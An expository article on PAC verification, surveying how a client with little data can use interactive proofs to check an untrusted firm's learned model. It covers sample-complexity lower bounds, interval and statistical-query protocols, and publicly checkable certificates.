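# PAC verification after Goldwasser et al.: what can be checked with less data than learning needs

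## What does it mean to verify a learned model without learning it again?

PAC verification is a topic in theoretical computer science, on the border between learning theory and the theory of proofs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. Suppose a firm offers a machine-learning model to a client that has only a little data. The firm says it collected plenty of good data and trained the model well, but the client has no reason to believe this. The client wants to know whether the model is close to the best one available, without gathering enough data to train its own. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) posed the problem in this form and gave the first answers.

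In the MIT lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set (examples kept out of training). Whether the buyer should pay also depends on how accurate other models could be. The seller has done a good job if no comparable model could get past 81%, but the model is a bad buy if a competent rival could reach 95%.

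The client needs a guarantee about the model itself, however the firm produced it. Cryptographers have general methods for proving that a program ran exactly as promised, but Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) explain in the full version of their paper why such a proof about the training program would not be enough. A faultless run can produce a bad model if the data is skewed, or if training gets stuck at a poor solution even though the data is good.

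### The best model in the class

Learning theorists give "the best one available" a precise meaning by fixing a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate models chosen in advance. Each model takes an input and predicts a label, 0 or 1. An unknown probability distribution D generates labelled examples. Write err(h) for the probability that a model h gets the label of a fresh example wrong, and opt for the lowest error that any model in the class achieves. (Strictly, opt is the greatest lower bound on those errors, since an infinite class may have no single best member.) Agnostic learning is the task of finding, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model with

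err(h) ≤ opt + ε.

"Agnostic" means that we don't assume the class contains a perfect model. If opt is 0.15 and ε is 0.01, any model with error up to 0.16 is acceptable.

How much data this takes depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class consists of models that each pick an interval on a line and label points inside it 1 and points outside it 0. This class can label any two points in all four ways, because an interval can contain both, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. If a model may use up to 50 separate intervals, the same reasoning gives 100.

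Agnostic learning takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, or d/ε² for short when δ is fixed. The factor 1/ε² comes from measuring a frequency to within ε, as in an opinion poll. The factor d is there because the learner has to measure every model in the class at once. It can choose the model with the fewest mistakes on its sample, but this is safe only when the sample is so large that no model in the class looks much better on it than it really is. For the 50-interval class and ε = 0.01, d/ε² is one million.

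### Why one error is easy to measure and the best error is not

To check the firm's model, the client has to compare two numbers, err(h) and opt. It can estimate err(h) by trying the model on fresh examples and counting mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 18,000 examples are enough to estimate the error to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the VC dimension of the class.

The second number is harder to check. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model with 15% error, which could be very good or very poor compared with the rest of the class. Producing a better model is enough to prove that it is poor, but proving that it is good requires showing that no model in the class does much better, and the class usually contains infinitely many.

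A small sample can be useless for estimating opt. Suppose the data fall on d points that the class can label in every way, and the client's sample contains no point twice. Then some model in the class fits the sample perfectly, whatever the labels are. The lowest error on the sample is therefore zero both when the labels follow a rule in the class, where opt is 0, and when they are coin flips, where opt is one half.

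The firm has far more data and may know roughly what opt is. But it has a motive to overstate it, because a high opt makes its model look good. So the client needs a way to use what the firm knows without having to trust the firm.

### Interactive proofs and the definition

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, are conversations of this sort. A verifier with limited resources questions a powerful prover whom he does not trust, and accepts or rejects the prover's claim. In a standard classroom example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to him, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the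 same she can only guess, however powerful she is, because the coin toss was private. Her chance of guessing right twenty times running is about one in a million.

The best-known theorem about conversations like this, IP = PSPACE, is that an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024, *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*). In that setting both parties can read the problem in full, but here the verifier sees only random examples from the distribution D.

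In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2026) state the definition of PAC verification as follows. A verifier V and a prover P each draw their own random examples from a distribution D. They exchange messages, and then V outputs either a model h or the word "reject". A hypothesis class is PAC verifiable if some V and some honest P meet two conditions for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution D under consideration.

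Completeness concerns the honest prover. When V talks to P,

Pr[h ≠ reject and err(h) ≤ opt + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Soundness concerns everyone else. For every prover P′,

Pr[h = reject or err(h) ≤ opt + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

"Every prover" includes a malicious P′ with unlimited computing power. P′ may know D exactly, along with ε and δ, while the verifier has only its small sample. The only restriction is that P′ cannot see the verifier's private examples and coin tosses. Because the guarantee holds however much P′ computes, it does not depend on any cryptographic scheme being secure.

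Soundness protects the client from a bad model but doesn't promise it a good one, because a dishonest firm can always cause a rejection, for example by sending nonsense. It limits how often a bad model gets through, but this doesn't mean that an accepted model is good with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05 and a hundred firms approach the client, all of them fraudulent, about five may succeed, and every model the client accepts will be bad.

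A verifier that ignored the prover and learned a model itself would also satisfy both conditions, so the definition is only interesting when V uses less data than learning requires, or a kind of data that is easier to get.

In a proper protocol, the verifier outputs only models from the class, while in an improper one it may output any function. A weaker version of the guarantee replaces opt with a multiple of it, such as 2·opt + ε, so if opt is 15%, the client might get a model that errs more than 30% of the time. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) uses two families of distributions, one on which the honest prover must succeed and one on which no prover may cheat. This allows a protocol that works only on well-behaved data but prevents cheating on all data.

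### Why the honest prover must be efficient too

Goldwasser and colleagues also require the proof system to be doubly efficient, meaning that the running time and sample sizes of both the verifier and the honest prover grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and quantities such as d. Soundness must still hold against dishonest provers with unlimited running time and samples.

Without a limit on the honest prover's resources, the problem nearly disappears. Suppose that a fixed function determines the correct label of every input. An honest prover with unlimited resources could send the verifier the entire function, and the verifier could catch any version with many errors by trying it on a few labelled examples. For inputs of 100 bits, however, a full table of labels has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, which no firm could compile. Gur and colleagues prove that a constant number of labelled examples is enough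 for any class of such functions if the honest prover may be unbounded, but a protocol that a firm could run can't rely on an unbounded prover.

### When the class contains a perfect model

Verification is easy, even with an efficient prover, when the client knows that some model in the class makes no mistakes. Then opt, the hard half of the comparison, is zero, and the client only has to check err(h).

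The client draws m labelled examples and accepts the firm's model if it gets all of them right. A model with error above ε gets one example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 examples. The number does not depend on the VC dimension d, whereas learning needs at least on the order of d/ε examples even when a perfect model exists, so the gap grows without limit as d increases.

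A test that rejects a model for a single mistake could reject an honest firm's model with a tiny error, if the sample happens to include a case it gets wrong. To reduce this risk, the firm can use its larger dataset to push the error far below ε, or the client can allow a few mistakes and use a constant factor more examples. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a check of this kind, with few examples, also works when opt is known only to be at most ε/2.

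A perfect model rarely exists for real data, because labels contain errors and two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Without a perfect model, the client again does not know opt, so nearly all the research on PAC verification is about the agnostic case.

### The first results and their precursor

Whether verification needs less data than learning depends on the class. Goldwasser and colleagues found one class that a verifier can check with roughly the square root of the data needed to learn it, and another for which proper verification takes about as much data as learning. They also found that a verifier restricted to random examples can sometimes handle a class that researchers believe no one can learn efficiently from random examples alone. The verifier does this by hiding examples it already knows among its questions to the prover. A client therefore can't tell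 from the VC dimension alone whether delegating a learning task to an untrusted firm is worthwhile.

The idea of proving things about an unknown distribution is slightly older than PAC verification. In *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, Chiesa and Gur (2017) studied a verifier who draws samples from a distribution and questions an all-powerful prover about whether the distribution has some property or is far from having it. Mutreja and Shafer call this a closely related precursor, because "this model is nearly the best in its class" is a property of the distribution that generates the data. The main differences are that Chiesa and Gur let the honest prover know the distribution completely and did not consider learning. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025) describe a recent surge of interest in this line of work in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*.

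### What the guarantee leaves out

PAC verification bounds only the average error on one distribution, so a dishonest firm can still do considerable harm to a small group. Suppose the best model in the class errs on 2% of inputs and ε is 0.01, which sets the limit at 3%. The firm takes that model and changes its answers on inputs it chooses that make up 0.5% of the distribution, perhaps all the loan applicants from one town. The error rises to at most 2.5%, so the tampered model meets the guarantee and the verifier need not reject it. A proper protocol narrows the firm's options by requiring the model to belong to the class, but a rich class may well contain the tampered model.

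A smaller ε helps only up to a point. When the data needed grows as 1/ε², lowering ε from 0.01 to just below 0.005 takes about four times as much data. To rule out tampering with one input in a million, the client would need about a hundred million times as much.

The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that supplied the client's examples, so it no longer holds if next year's applicants differ from this year's. And it only compares the model with the best one in the class, so if the best model errs 40% of the time, a model that errs 41% of the time passes.

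A client who cares about a particular input needs a different kind of proof. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to prove each answer to a verification algorithm. For every input, the algorithm rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whichever model produced it. The paper tests this on simple arithmetic, but each new task needs its own verification algorithm, which requires a precise definition of a correct answer. Predicting whether a particular borrower will repay a loan is not a task of that kind, so a guarantee about averages may be the most a client can get.

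## How much less data does verifying take than learning?

Checking a guarantee about average error is useful only if it takes the verifier far fewer labelled examples than the roughly d/ε² that learning needs. The first results on PAC verification left open whether, for some classes, this number could grow only like log d. Mutreja and Shafer proved that it cannot, because for every hypothesis class the verifier needs on the order of √d/ε² labelled examples. A prover's help can therefore reduce the factor d to √d, for example from a million to a thousand, but no further.

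The bound holds however many messages the two parties exchange, and whether or not the verifier's output has to belong to the class. It also holds when the honest prover knows the distribution exactly and has unlimited computing power. The bound applies to verifiers that must work for every distribution, including those with noisy labels, so it doesn't conflict with the check that needs little data when the class contains a perfect model.

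### Telling coin flips from biased labels

The proof uses d points that the class can label in every possible way, and compares two sources of data on them. In the first, each example is one of the d points, picked at random, with a label decided by a fair coin toss. Every model is wrong half the time on this data, so opt is 1/2. In the second, a secret rule, chosen at random, assigns a label to each point. The points are again picked at random, but each example's label matches the rule with probability 1/2 + 4ε. The class contains the secret rule, so opt is 1/2 − 4ε. With ε = 0.1, the labels match the rule 90% of the time and opt is 0.1.

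A point seen only once gives no information about which source it came from, because the secret rule is as likely to favour 1 as 0 there. Only repeated points help, because two labels at the same point agree with probability 1/2 if they are coin flips and 1/2 + 32ε² if they follow a rule, which is 82% for ε = 0.1.

In the birthday paradox, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday because the group contains 253 pairs. Similarly, t examples spread over d points contain about t²/(2d) pairs that share a point. Detecting a bias of about ε² in how often these pairs agree takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs, just as measuring an error rate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. Setting t²/d equal to 1/ε⁴ gives t = √d/ε². Liam Paninski published a proof in 2008 that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

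The rest of the proof turns any verifier into a test of this kind. Suppose a statistician has examples from one of the two sources and wants to know which. She can run both sides of a verification protocol herself, giving the verifier examples from the unknown source and the honest prover coin-flip data, which she can produce by picking points at random and tossing a coin to label each one. If the verifier outputs a model, she measures its error on fewer than 3/ε² further examples from the unknown source. She concludes that the labels follow a rule if the verifier rejects or the measured error is at most 1/2 − 2ε, and that they are coin flips otherwise.

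If the source is coin flips, her simulated prover is honest, so the verifier probably accepts a model, whose error is 1/2. If the labels follow a rule, her prover is using the wrong data, but soundness holds against any prover. The verifier therefore probably either rejects or outputs a model with error at most opt + ε, which is 1/2 − 3ε and low enough for her to notice. With δ = 1/3, she is right with probability at least 7/12 in both cases. Paninski's theorem applies to any test that reliable, so the verifier's examples and her 3/ε² extra ones must total at least on the order of √d/ε².

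A more powerful prover makes no difference, because only examples from the unknown source count in the theorem. The coin-flip distribution is completely known, so the statistician can simulate even a prover who knows it exactly.

The theorem mainly describes how the amount of data needed grows. The explicit bound in the proof, (0.005√d − 3)/ε², is positive only when d exceeds 360,000.

### Classes for which verification saves almost nothing

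Verifying some classes takes far more than √d examples. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed classes on a domain of N points in which every model labels exactly half the points 1 and the rest 0. These classes have VC dimension at most on the order of √N · log N, but a proper verifier, which must output a model from the class, needs at least on the order of √N examples. That is as many as learning takes, up to a logarithmic factor.

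In the hard case, every label is 1, and the verifier doesn't know which points occur in the data. Each model labels half the domain 0 and is wrong there, so a model is good if points from that half rarely occur. With fewer than about √N examples, the verifier probably never sees the same point twice. Without repeats, it can't tell data spread over the whole domain from data confined to the half that some model labels 1.

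When the data cover the whole domain evenly, every model errs half the time, and the honest prover has to get one of them accepted. When the data come only from the 1-half of a model f₁, f₁ makes no errors, but a dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did. The sample looks the same to the verifier, so the verifier accepts the same model. But the sample is equally consistent with data from the 1-half of another model, f₂. Goldwasser and colleagues chose the class so that any two of these halves share at most three-quarters of their points, so no model in the class can be nearly perfect for both f₁ and f₂.

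The argument fails if verification is improper, meaning that the verifier may output any function. The prover could then propose the function that always answers 1, and a few examples would confirm that it makes no mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how much data improper verification needs when labels are noisy. Mutreja and Shafer's bound is lower, but it covers improper verification and applies to every class.

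### How a verifier checks a union of intervals

The first class known to need only about √d examples for verification consists of chains of d thresholds. The line is divided into d fixed sections, and within each section a model's label switches once, from 0 to 1. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover shows that opt is high by pointing out errors that no model can avoid. For a single threshold, suppose that 5% of the data are 1s to the left of some point and another 5% are 0s to its right. A threshold that gets any of those 1s right switches to 1 before the 0s, so it gets all of the 0s wrong. Every threshold therefore errs on at least 5% of the data. But a threshold placed at the point errs on both groups, 10% of the data, and it may be the best one the prover can find. Because of this gap, the protocol guarantees only an error of at most 2·opt + ε.

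The prover's help is necessary here. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that without a prover, even deciding whether opt is low or high for this class takes nearly d examples.

Mutreja and Shafer removed the factor of 2 and extended the result to all unions of d intervals. (Such a class has VC dimension 2d, but the factor of two doesn't matter for orders of magnitude.) Their prover sends a summary of its data, and the verifier finds the model itself:

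1. The prover cuts the line into 12d/ε pieces, each containing the same number of its own examples. It sends the verifier the cut points and, for each piece, the fraction of all its examples that lie there with label 1 and the fraction with label 0.
2. The verifier checks that the two fractions for each piece add up to ε/(12d), the piece's equal share, and rejects if they don't.
3. The verifier reduces each of its own examples to a piece and a label. It then runs an identity test, which uses samples to decide whether an unknown distribution matches a fully described one or is far from it. Here "far" means a total variation distance above ε/6, where total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.
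4. If the test passes, the verifier computes which union of d intervals has the lowest error on the reported distribution, and outputs it. This step takes no more data, and the computation takes polynomial time.

The protocol works because every model has nearly the same error on the reported distribution as on the real one. If the prover's report is within ε/6 of the truth, false figures can shift a model's error by at most ε/6. Replacing exact positions with pieces causes a second discrepancy, but only in pieces where the model switches between 0 and 1. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints, so it switches in at most 2d pieces. The reported weight of these pieces is at most 2d · ε/(12d) = ε/6, so their real weight is at most ε/3. The two discrepancies together change each model's error by at most ε/2, so the model with the lowest error on the reported distribution has a real error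 within ε of the best model's.

An identity test on n possible outcomes needs on the order of √n/ε² samples. Here n is 24d/ε, since each piece can occur with either label. The verifier therefore needs about √d/ε^2.5 examples. The table gives the numbers of examples needed for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| | Order of growth | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without a prover | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
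| Lower bound for any verifier | √d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Verifier in the interval protocol | √d/ε^2.5 | about 32,000 |
| Honest prover in the interval protocol | d²/ε⁴ | 1,000,000,000,000 |

In this example the line has 1.2 million pieces, so a verifier's 32,000 examples miss most of them. Only about 400 pairs of examples would fall in the same piece. This is enough data to check a distribution that someone else has described, but far too little to estimate it from scratch.

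### Why the honest prover pays more than a learner

The honest prover needs a million times as much data as a client who learned the model alone, because its report must be far more accurate than soundness requires to be sure of passing the identity test. The test must reject reports that are off by more than ε/6, about 0.017 in the example, but it is only guaranteed to accept reports whose error is √n times smaller than that. With 2.4 million outcomes, √n is about 1,550, so an honest report has to be accurate to within about 0.00001.

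Estimating a distribution on n outcomes to within total variation distance η takes on the order of n/η² samples. With n of order d/ε and η of order ε/√n, this is on the order of d²/ε⁴. A learner needs much less precision, because it only has to estimate each model's error to within about ε.

The protocol thus lets the client use less data, but the firm needs an enormous amount. The firm's single message doesn't depend on the client, so the firm could send the same report to other clients. By the table's figures, though, about a million clients would have to share it before the total data used fell below what they would need to learn separately. The protocol makes sense if data costs the firm almost nothing, or if the client can't get more.

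### Testing only what the class can detect

The identity test in the interval protocol does more than the verifier needs. It compares the probabilities of all events, although the verifier only needs to know that each model in the class has the error that the report implies. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Mark Bun, Rathin Desai and Renato Ferreira Pinto study tests that look only for differences of a limited kind. They fix a set F of yes-or-no functions, called distinguishers, and define the distance between distributions P and Q as

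dist_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|,

the largest gap between the averages of any one distinguisher under P and under Q. If F contains every yes-or-no function, this is total variation distance.

For verification, the natural distinguishers are functions that indicate whether a given model gets an example wrong. The average of such a function is the model's error, so if two distributions are close in this distance, every model has nearly the same error on both. In the resulting protocol, the prover sends a description of the whole distribution along with the best model. The verifier uses these distinguishers to test the description against its data, then checks without further data that the model is the best one for that description. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto prove that the verifier needs only as many examples as a test that uses the models themselves as distinguishers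 and works for any reference distribution.

For unions of d intervals, a suitable test already existed. Using it reduces the number of examples the verifier needs from √d/ε^2.5 to √d/ε², which matches the lower bound in both d and ε. In the example above, the verifier needs 10,000 examples instead of 32,000.

The same method also works in higher dimensions, for unions of k disjoint rectangles whose sides are parallel to the axes. In any fixed dimension n, the verifier needs about k^(6/7) examples, multiplied by logⁿ(k) and a large power of 1/ε, whereas learning needs a number roughly proportional to k. The saving is small. For k = 10,000 in the plane, k^(6/7) is about 2,700, but the factor log²(k) is about 85, so their product is well above k. If the hidden constants are ignored, k has to exceed 10²⁴ before the formula for the plane falls below k. Still, the result shows that savings aren't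 confined to one-dimensional classes.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto also prove a lower bound that depends on how the inputs are distributed. Mutreja and Shafer's bound comes from a worst-case distribution, so verification might still need fewer examples on ordinary data. The newer bound applies to protocols that need to work only when the inputs follow one known distribution but must still prevent cheating on all data. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise. When m inputs from the known distribution are labeled by coin flips, the Rademacher complexity is the average amount by which the best-fitting model's accuracy on them exceeds one half. If it is above 4ε for some m of at least order 1/ε⁴, the verifier needs at least on the order of √m examples. On d points that the class can label in every way, the complexity falls roughly like √(d/m), so the bound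 is about √d/ε. This is weaker in ε than Mutreja and Shafer's bound, but the method also works for distributions that theirs does not cover.

All these protocols assume that the honest prover has a complete description of the distribution, which no firm has. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto studied how much data the verifier needs and didn't try to limit the prover's resources, though they suspect that efficient versions exist for their concrete classes. So their √d/ε² protocol for intervals doesn't show that a firm could act as the prover with fewer than the 10¹² examples in the table.

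### How 300 labels can be enough

The lower bound seems to conflict with a result of Gur and colleagues. When the honest prover is unbounded, their protocol works for any finite class with on the order of 1/ε labelled examples, regardless of d. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 examples.

The verifier also draws unlabelled examples, enough to bring the total to the order of d/ε². It shuffles the labelled examples in among them and sends all the inputs to the prover without labels. The prover returns a label for every input and a model it claims is nearly the best on this batch. The verifier compares the returned labels with the 300 or so it already knows, and rejects if any differ. The prover can't tell which inputs the verifier will check, so if it mislabels more than a fraction ε/8 of the batch, the verifier catches it with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Fewer wrong labels than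 that do little harm, because they change each model's error on the batch by at most ε/8.

The two parties then run a general interactive proof to confirm that the prover's model is nearly the best on the labelled batch. This step needs an unbounded prover, because the honest prover has to try every model in the class. The client still collects as many inputs as a learner would, but needs very few labels. This helps when inputs are cheap and labels are expensive, as with medical scans that a specialist has to read.

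This protocol gets below √d/ε² because it assumes that a fixed function determines the label of every input. A point that appears twice then always has the same label, so the coin-flip source in the lower bound can't occur. The unbounded prover and the unlabelled data don't explain the improvement. Mutreja and Shafer's bound already allows for unbounded provers, and Goldwasser and colleagues had also described a version of the protocol in which the verifier does the fitting and the prover only looks up labels. In Mutreja and Shafer's hard case, the inputs are spread evenly over d known points, so the verifier could generate unlabelled examples by itself.

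The check fails when labels are coin flips, because even an honest prover can't know the verifier's labels. It would match each one with probability one half, so its chance of matching all 300 would be practically zero. Much milder noise also breaks the protocol. If the prover always gives the likelier label and that label is right 90% of the time, its chance of matching all 300 is about 2 in 100 trillion.

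The verifier could allow some mismatches, but it doesn't know how many an honest prover would make. Suppose it allows half the labels to differ, so that an honest prover can pass when the labels are coin flips. Then a dishonest prover can also pass when the labels follow a rule 90% of the time, by returning random labels and claiming that the data is pure noise. To catch this, the verifier has to tell biased labels from coin flips, which takes on the order of √d/ε² labelled examples.

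A real client needs to know whether the firm can find out the same labels that the client has. A firm that classifies photographs can pay someone to label each picture, and if the right answer is clear, that label will match the client's. But a firm that predicts loan repayments can't look up whether the client's own borrowers repaid.

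## Can an untrusted party answer a learning algorithm's queries?

Some learning algorithms need labels for inputs they choose, as well as random examples. A chemist can often get such a label by making a compound and testing it, but a client with a fixed set of records can't. The client could send its queries to the firm, but the firm may lie. In the protocol for unlabelled batches, the client protected itself by mixing in inputs whose labels it already knew. The same precaution works for chosen inputs, provided the queries look like ordinary data.

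### Why it helps to choose the input

Suppose each input is a long string of bits, and its label depends on whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. This rule is called a parity. Suppose also that a random 10% of the inputs have the wrong label. No one knows an efficient way to find the secret subset from random examples alone.

Finding the subset is easy if the learner can choose its inputs. To test the seventh bit, for example, it takes a random input, flips that bit and asks for the labels of both versions. If both labels follow the rule, they differ exactly when the seventh bit belongs to the subset. Both follow the rule at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many random inputs determines whether the bit belongs. Random examples don't allow this test, because two long random strings almost never differ in just one place.

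### Hiding a known example

Goldwasser and colleagues found a way for a client to get such labels from an untrusted firm, and Gur and colleagues turned it into a general method. The firm first states its result, and the client tests it by asking for the labels of Q inputs:

1. The client takes one of its own random labelled examples and secretly picks a position between 1 and Q.
2. It puts the known input in that position and builds the other Q − 1 questions around it. In the parity test Q is 2, and the known input can serve as either version.
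3. As before, it sends the inputs without labels and rejects if the firm mislabels the one it knows.

The firm can't tell which input the client knows, so a single lie goes undetected with probability 1 − 1/Q. For Q = 100, that is 99% in one round, but only about 5% over 300 rounds if the firm lies once in each.

A firm might lie in only a few rounds, so the client completes the whole test in every round and follows the majority of the verdicts. The proof uses 200·Q·ln(1/δ) rounds, or about 60,000 for Q = 100 and δ = 0.05. If the firm lies in 300 rounds or more, the client catches it with probability at least 95%. If it lies in fewer, more than 99% of the rounds are honest and the rest can't change the majority. Each round takes one random example, so the client needs about 60,000 examples, and the firm has to label about six million inputs.

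The method needs each question, taken by itself, to follow the same distribution as the client's random examples. The parity test meets this requirement when all strings are equally likely, because flipping one bit of a uniformly random string gives another uniformly random string. Real data rarely has this property. If flipping a bit in a medical record marks a male patient as pregnant, the firm knows that the client has no such record and can safely lie about it.

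The client must also choose all its questions before seeing any answers, or it couldn't build them around the known example. Every input must also have a definite label that an honest firm can find out, as in the protocol for unlabelled batches.

### Parities, juntas and circuits

Gur and colleagues applied the method to three learning problems, all with uniformly random n-bit strings. One is to find the parities that a function most resembles. If labels are written as 1 and −1, every function on n bits is a weighted sum of parities, called Fourier characters in this role. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so at most 100 of the 2ⁿ parities can have a weight of 0.1 or more in absolute value. The number of examples needed to find these heavy parities grew with n in the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, but depends only on how heavy they are in the newer protocol.

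The verifier divides all the parities at random into enough groups that no two heavy ones are likely to share a group. It then estimates the sum of the fourth powers of the weights in each group, using the labels of four related inputs at a time. Fourth powers make a heavy parity stand out because one weight of 0.5 contributes 0.0625, while 10,000 weights of 0.005 contribute only about 0.000006 in total, although their squares have the same sum. These estimates give the sizes of the heavy weights, but not which parities they belong to. The prover names the heavy parities, and the verifier checks each one's weight against the estimate for its group.

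The second problem concerns juntas, functions that depend on only r of the n bits, when nobody knows which r. The verifier needs 2^r · poly(r/ε) examples, regardless of n, while the honest prover needs about r·2^r·log(n)/ε². The verifier therefore saves at most a factor of about log n, which only doubles when n grows from a thousand to a million.

The third is AC⁰[2], the class of circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. How to learn these circuits efficiently from random examples is a long-standing open problem, even when one of them fits perfectly. With a prover, the verifier needs only random examples, and both parties run in quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. However, the error may be as large as opt times some power of log n. If that power is 2 and n = 1,000, the factor is about 100, so an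 opt of 0.5% would allow an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

### Verifying an algorithm instead of a class

Many algorithms need only averages, such as the fraction of borrowers who are under 30 and default, and never query a particular input. A statistical query is a request for the average of a yes-or-no function over the data distribution, and any answer within τ of the true average counts as correct. The firm can answer from ordinary data, even if the labels are noisy and the distribution is unknown.

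Mutreja and Shafer study such algorithms with a new definition of verification. Many popular methods, including the usual ways of training neural networks, have no proof that they get close to the best model in a class. The new definition therefore compares the verifier's output h with the output h_A of a chosen algorithm A. Write L for the loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad an output is. Completeness and soundness work as before, but the condition on the output becomes

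L(h) ≤ E[L(h_A)] + ε.

The right-hand side uses the algorithm's expected loss because the verifier can't know how a particular run would have turned out on data it never saw.

One of their examples is a graph problem called vertex cover, which can be pictured as placing cameras at a town's road junctions so that every road has a camera at one or both ends. No efficient method is known for finding the smallest solution. A greedy algorithm goes through the roads in a fixed order and, if a road has no camera at either end, puts one at both. The roads where it adds cameras share no junctions, so any solution needs a separate camera for each of them, and the algorithm uses at most twice as many cameras as necessary. Sometimes it does better. With three roads in a row, it uses four cameras if it starts at one end, but only two, the minimum, if it starts in the middle.

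Suppose the client sees only randomly chosen roads from a map with N junctions, each with at most a fixed number of roads. Without the firm's help, it would have to see on the order of N roads to place the cameras. In the protocol, the firm sends a complete map, the client runs an identity test on it with about √N/ε² random roads, and then it runs the greedy algorithm on the firm's map. Each false or missing road changes the number of cameras by at most two, so a map that passes the test gives nearly the same number as the real map, and the cameras cover nearly all the real roads. The client therefore does about as well as the greedy algorithm would on the real map. If the algorithm is optimal there, the client gets a nearly optimal result, which a guarantee of "at most twice the minimum" would not ensure.

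### Checking a batch of averages

For algorithms that use statistical queries, Mutreja and Shafer have the verifier run the algorithm itself and pass the queries to the prover. An algorithm may send several queries in a batch, and together they divide the population into groups. For example, "is the borrower under 30?" and "does the borrower own a home?" divide borrowers into four groups, whose shares determine both answers. The number of groups is the batch's partition size s. The verifier asks the prover for each group's share, runs an identity test on the shares and adds the relevant ones to answer each query. This takes on the order of √s/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

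For small batches, a verifier can more simply estimate the q averages itself, using about log(q)/τ² examples. The identity test needs fewer examples only when a batch contains more than about 2^√s queries. A batch can contain up to 2^s, one for every combination of groups. With s = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, answering a full batch without a prover takes on the order of a million examples, while verifying a prover's answers takes about 10,000. The protocol again gives the honest prover far more data, s³/τ² examples, or 10¹⁴ in this case.

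One run of a randomised algorithm may do worse than average. The verifier therefore repeats the process about 8·ln(4/δ)/ε times (350 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05) and keeps the output that does best on fresh examples.

The guarantee also depends on how the queries are answered. The source of the answers, called an oracle, may return any number within τ of the true value. Mutreja and Shafer describe an extreme case in which an algorithm requests the average of a function that is always 0. The oracle returns a tiny number below τ whose digits encode the best model, and the algorithm decodes it. This answer counts as correct, but no verifier could compete with the algorithm. The algorithm's expected loss is therefore undefined until we specify which of the correct answers the oracle gives. The theorem assumes an oracle whose errors are nearly the most harmful that τ allows. A client who ran the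 algorithm on plenty of real data, where errors aren't chosen to do harm, might get a better result than the theorem guarantees.

### Why adaptive analysis is costly to run but cheap to check

In many algorithms, including gradient descent, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. This is called adaptive analysis, and it makes reusing data risky. Suppose labels are coin flips, and an analyst measures the accuracy of 1,000 random rules on a sample of 10,000 examples. About half of the rules do slightly better than 50% by luck. The analyst then asks for the accuracy of a majority vote among that half. Its true accuracy is 50%, but its accuracy on the sample is about 57%, because the analyst selected rules that happened to fit that sample.

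The best known methods answer k adaptive queries with roughly √k/τ² examples. Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2015 that growth like √k is unavoidable when the set of possible data points is very large. If all the queries are fixed in advance, about log(k)/τ² examples are enough. For a million queries and τ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 140,000 examples instead of ten million.

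Checking the answers takes relatively little data because the queries are fixed once the analysis is over. A single sample that played no part in choosing the queries can then test all the answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 88,000 examples are enough to estimate a million averages to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, less than five times as many as a single average needs.

### Certificates that anyone can check

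Checking by conversation means that the firm has to deal with every client separately. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, replaced the conversation with a certificate that the firm publishes once. For an algorithm that makes k adaptive queries and uses no randomness, it works as follows:

1. The firm runs the algorithm on its own data, using about √k/τ² examples. It publishes the resulting model and the list of answers that the algorithm received.
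2. A user reruns the algorithm with the published answers, which reproduces the queries. The user rejects if this run doesn't end in the published model.
3. The user estimates all k averages on their own data, using about log(k)/τ² examples, and rejects if any published answer is off by more than 2τ/3.

The firm and the user each measure the averages to within τ/3, so honest answers pass when both have data from the same distribution. If the user accepts, every published answer is within τ of the true average for the user's distribution. The algorithm could then have had the same run on the user's own data, so its guarantees for such data also hold for the model. A list of answers to a million queries takes up only about a megabyte.

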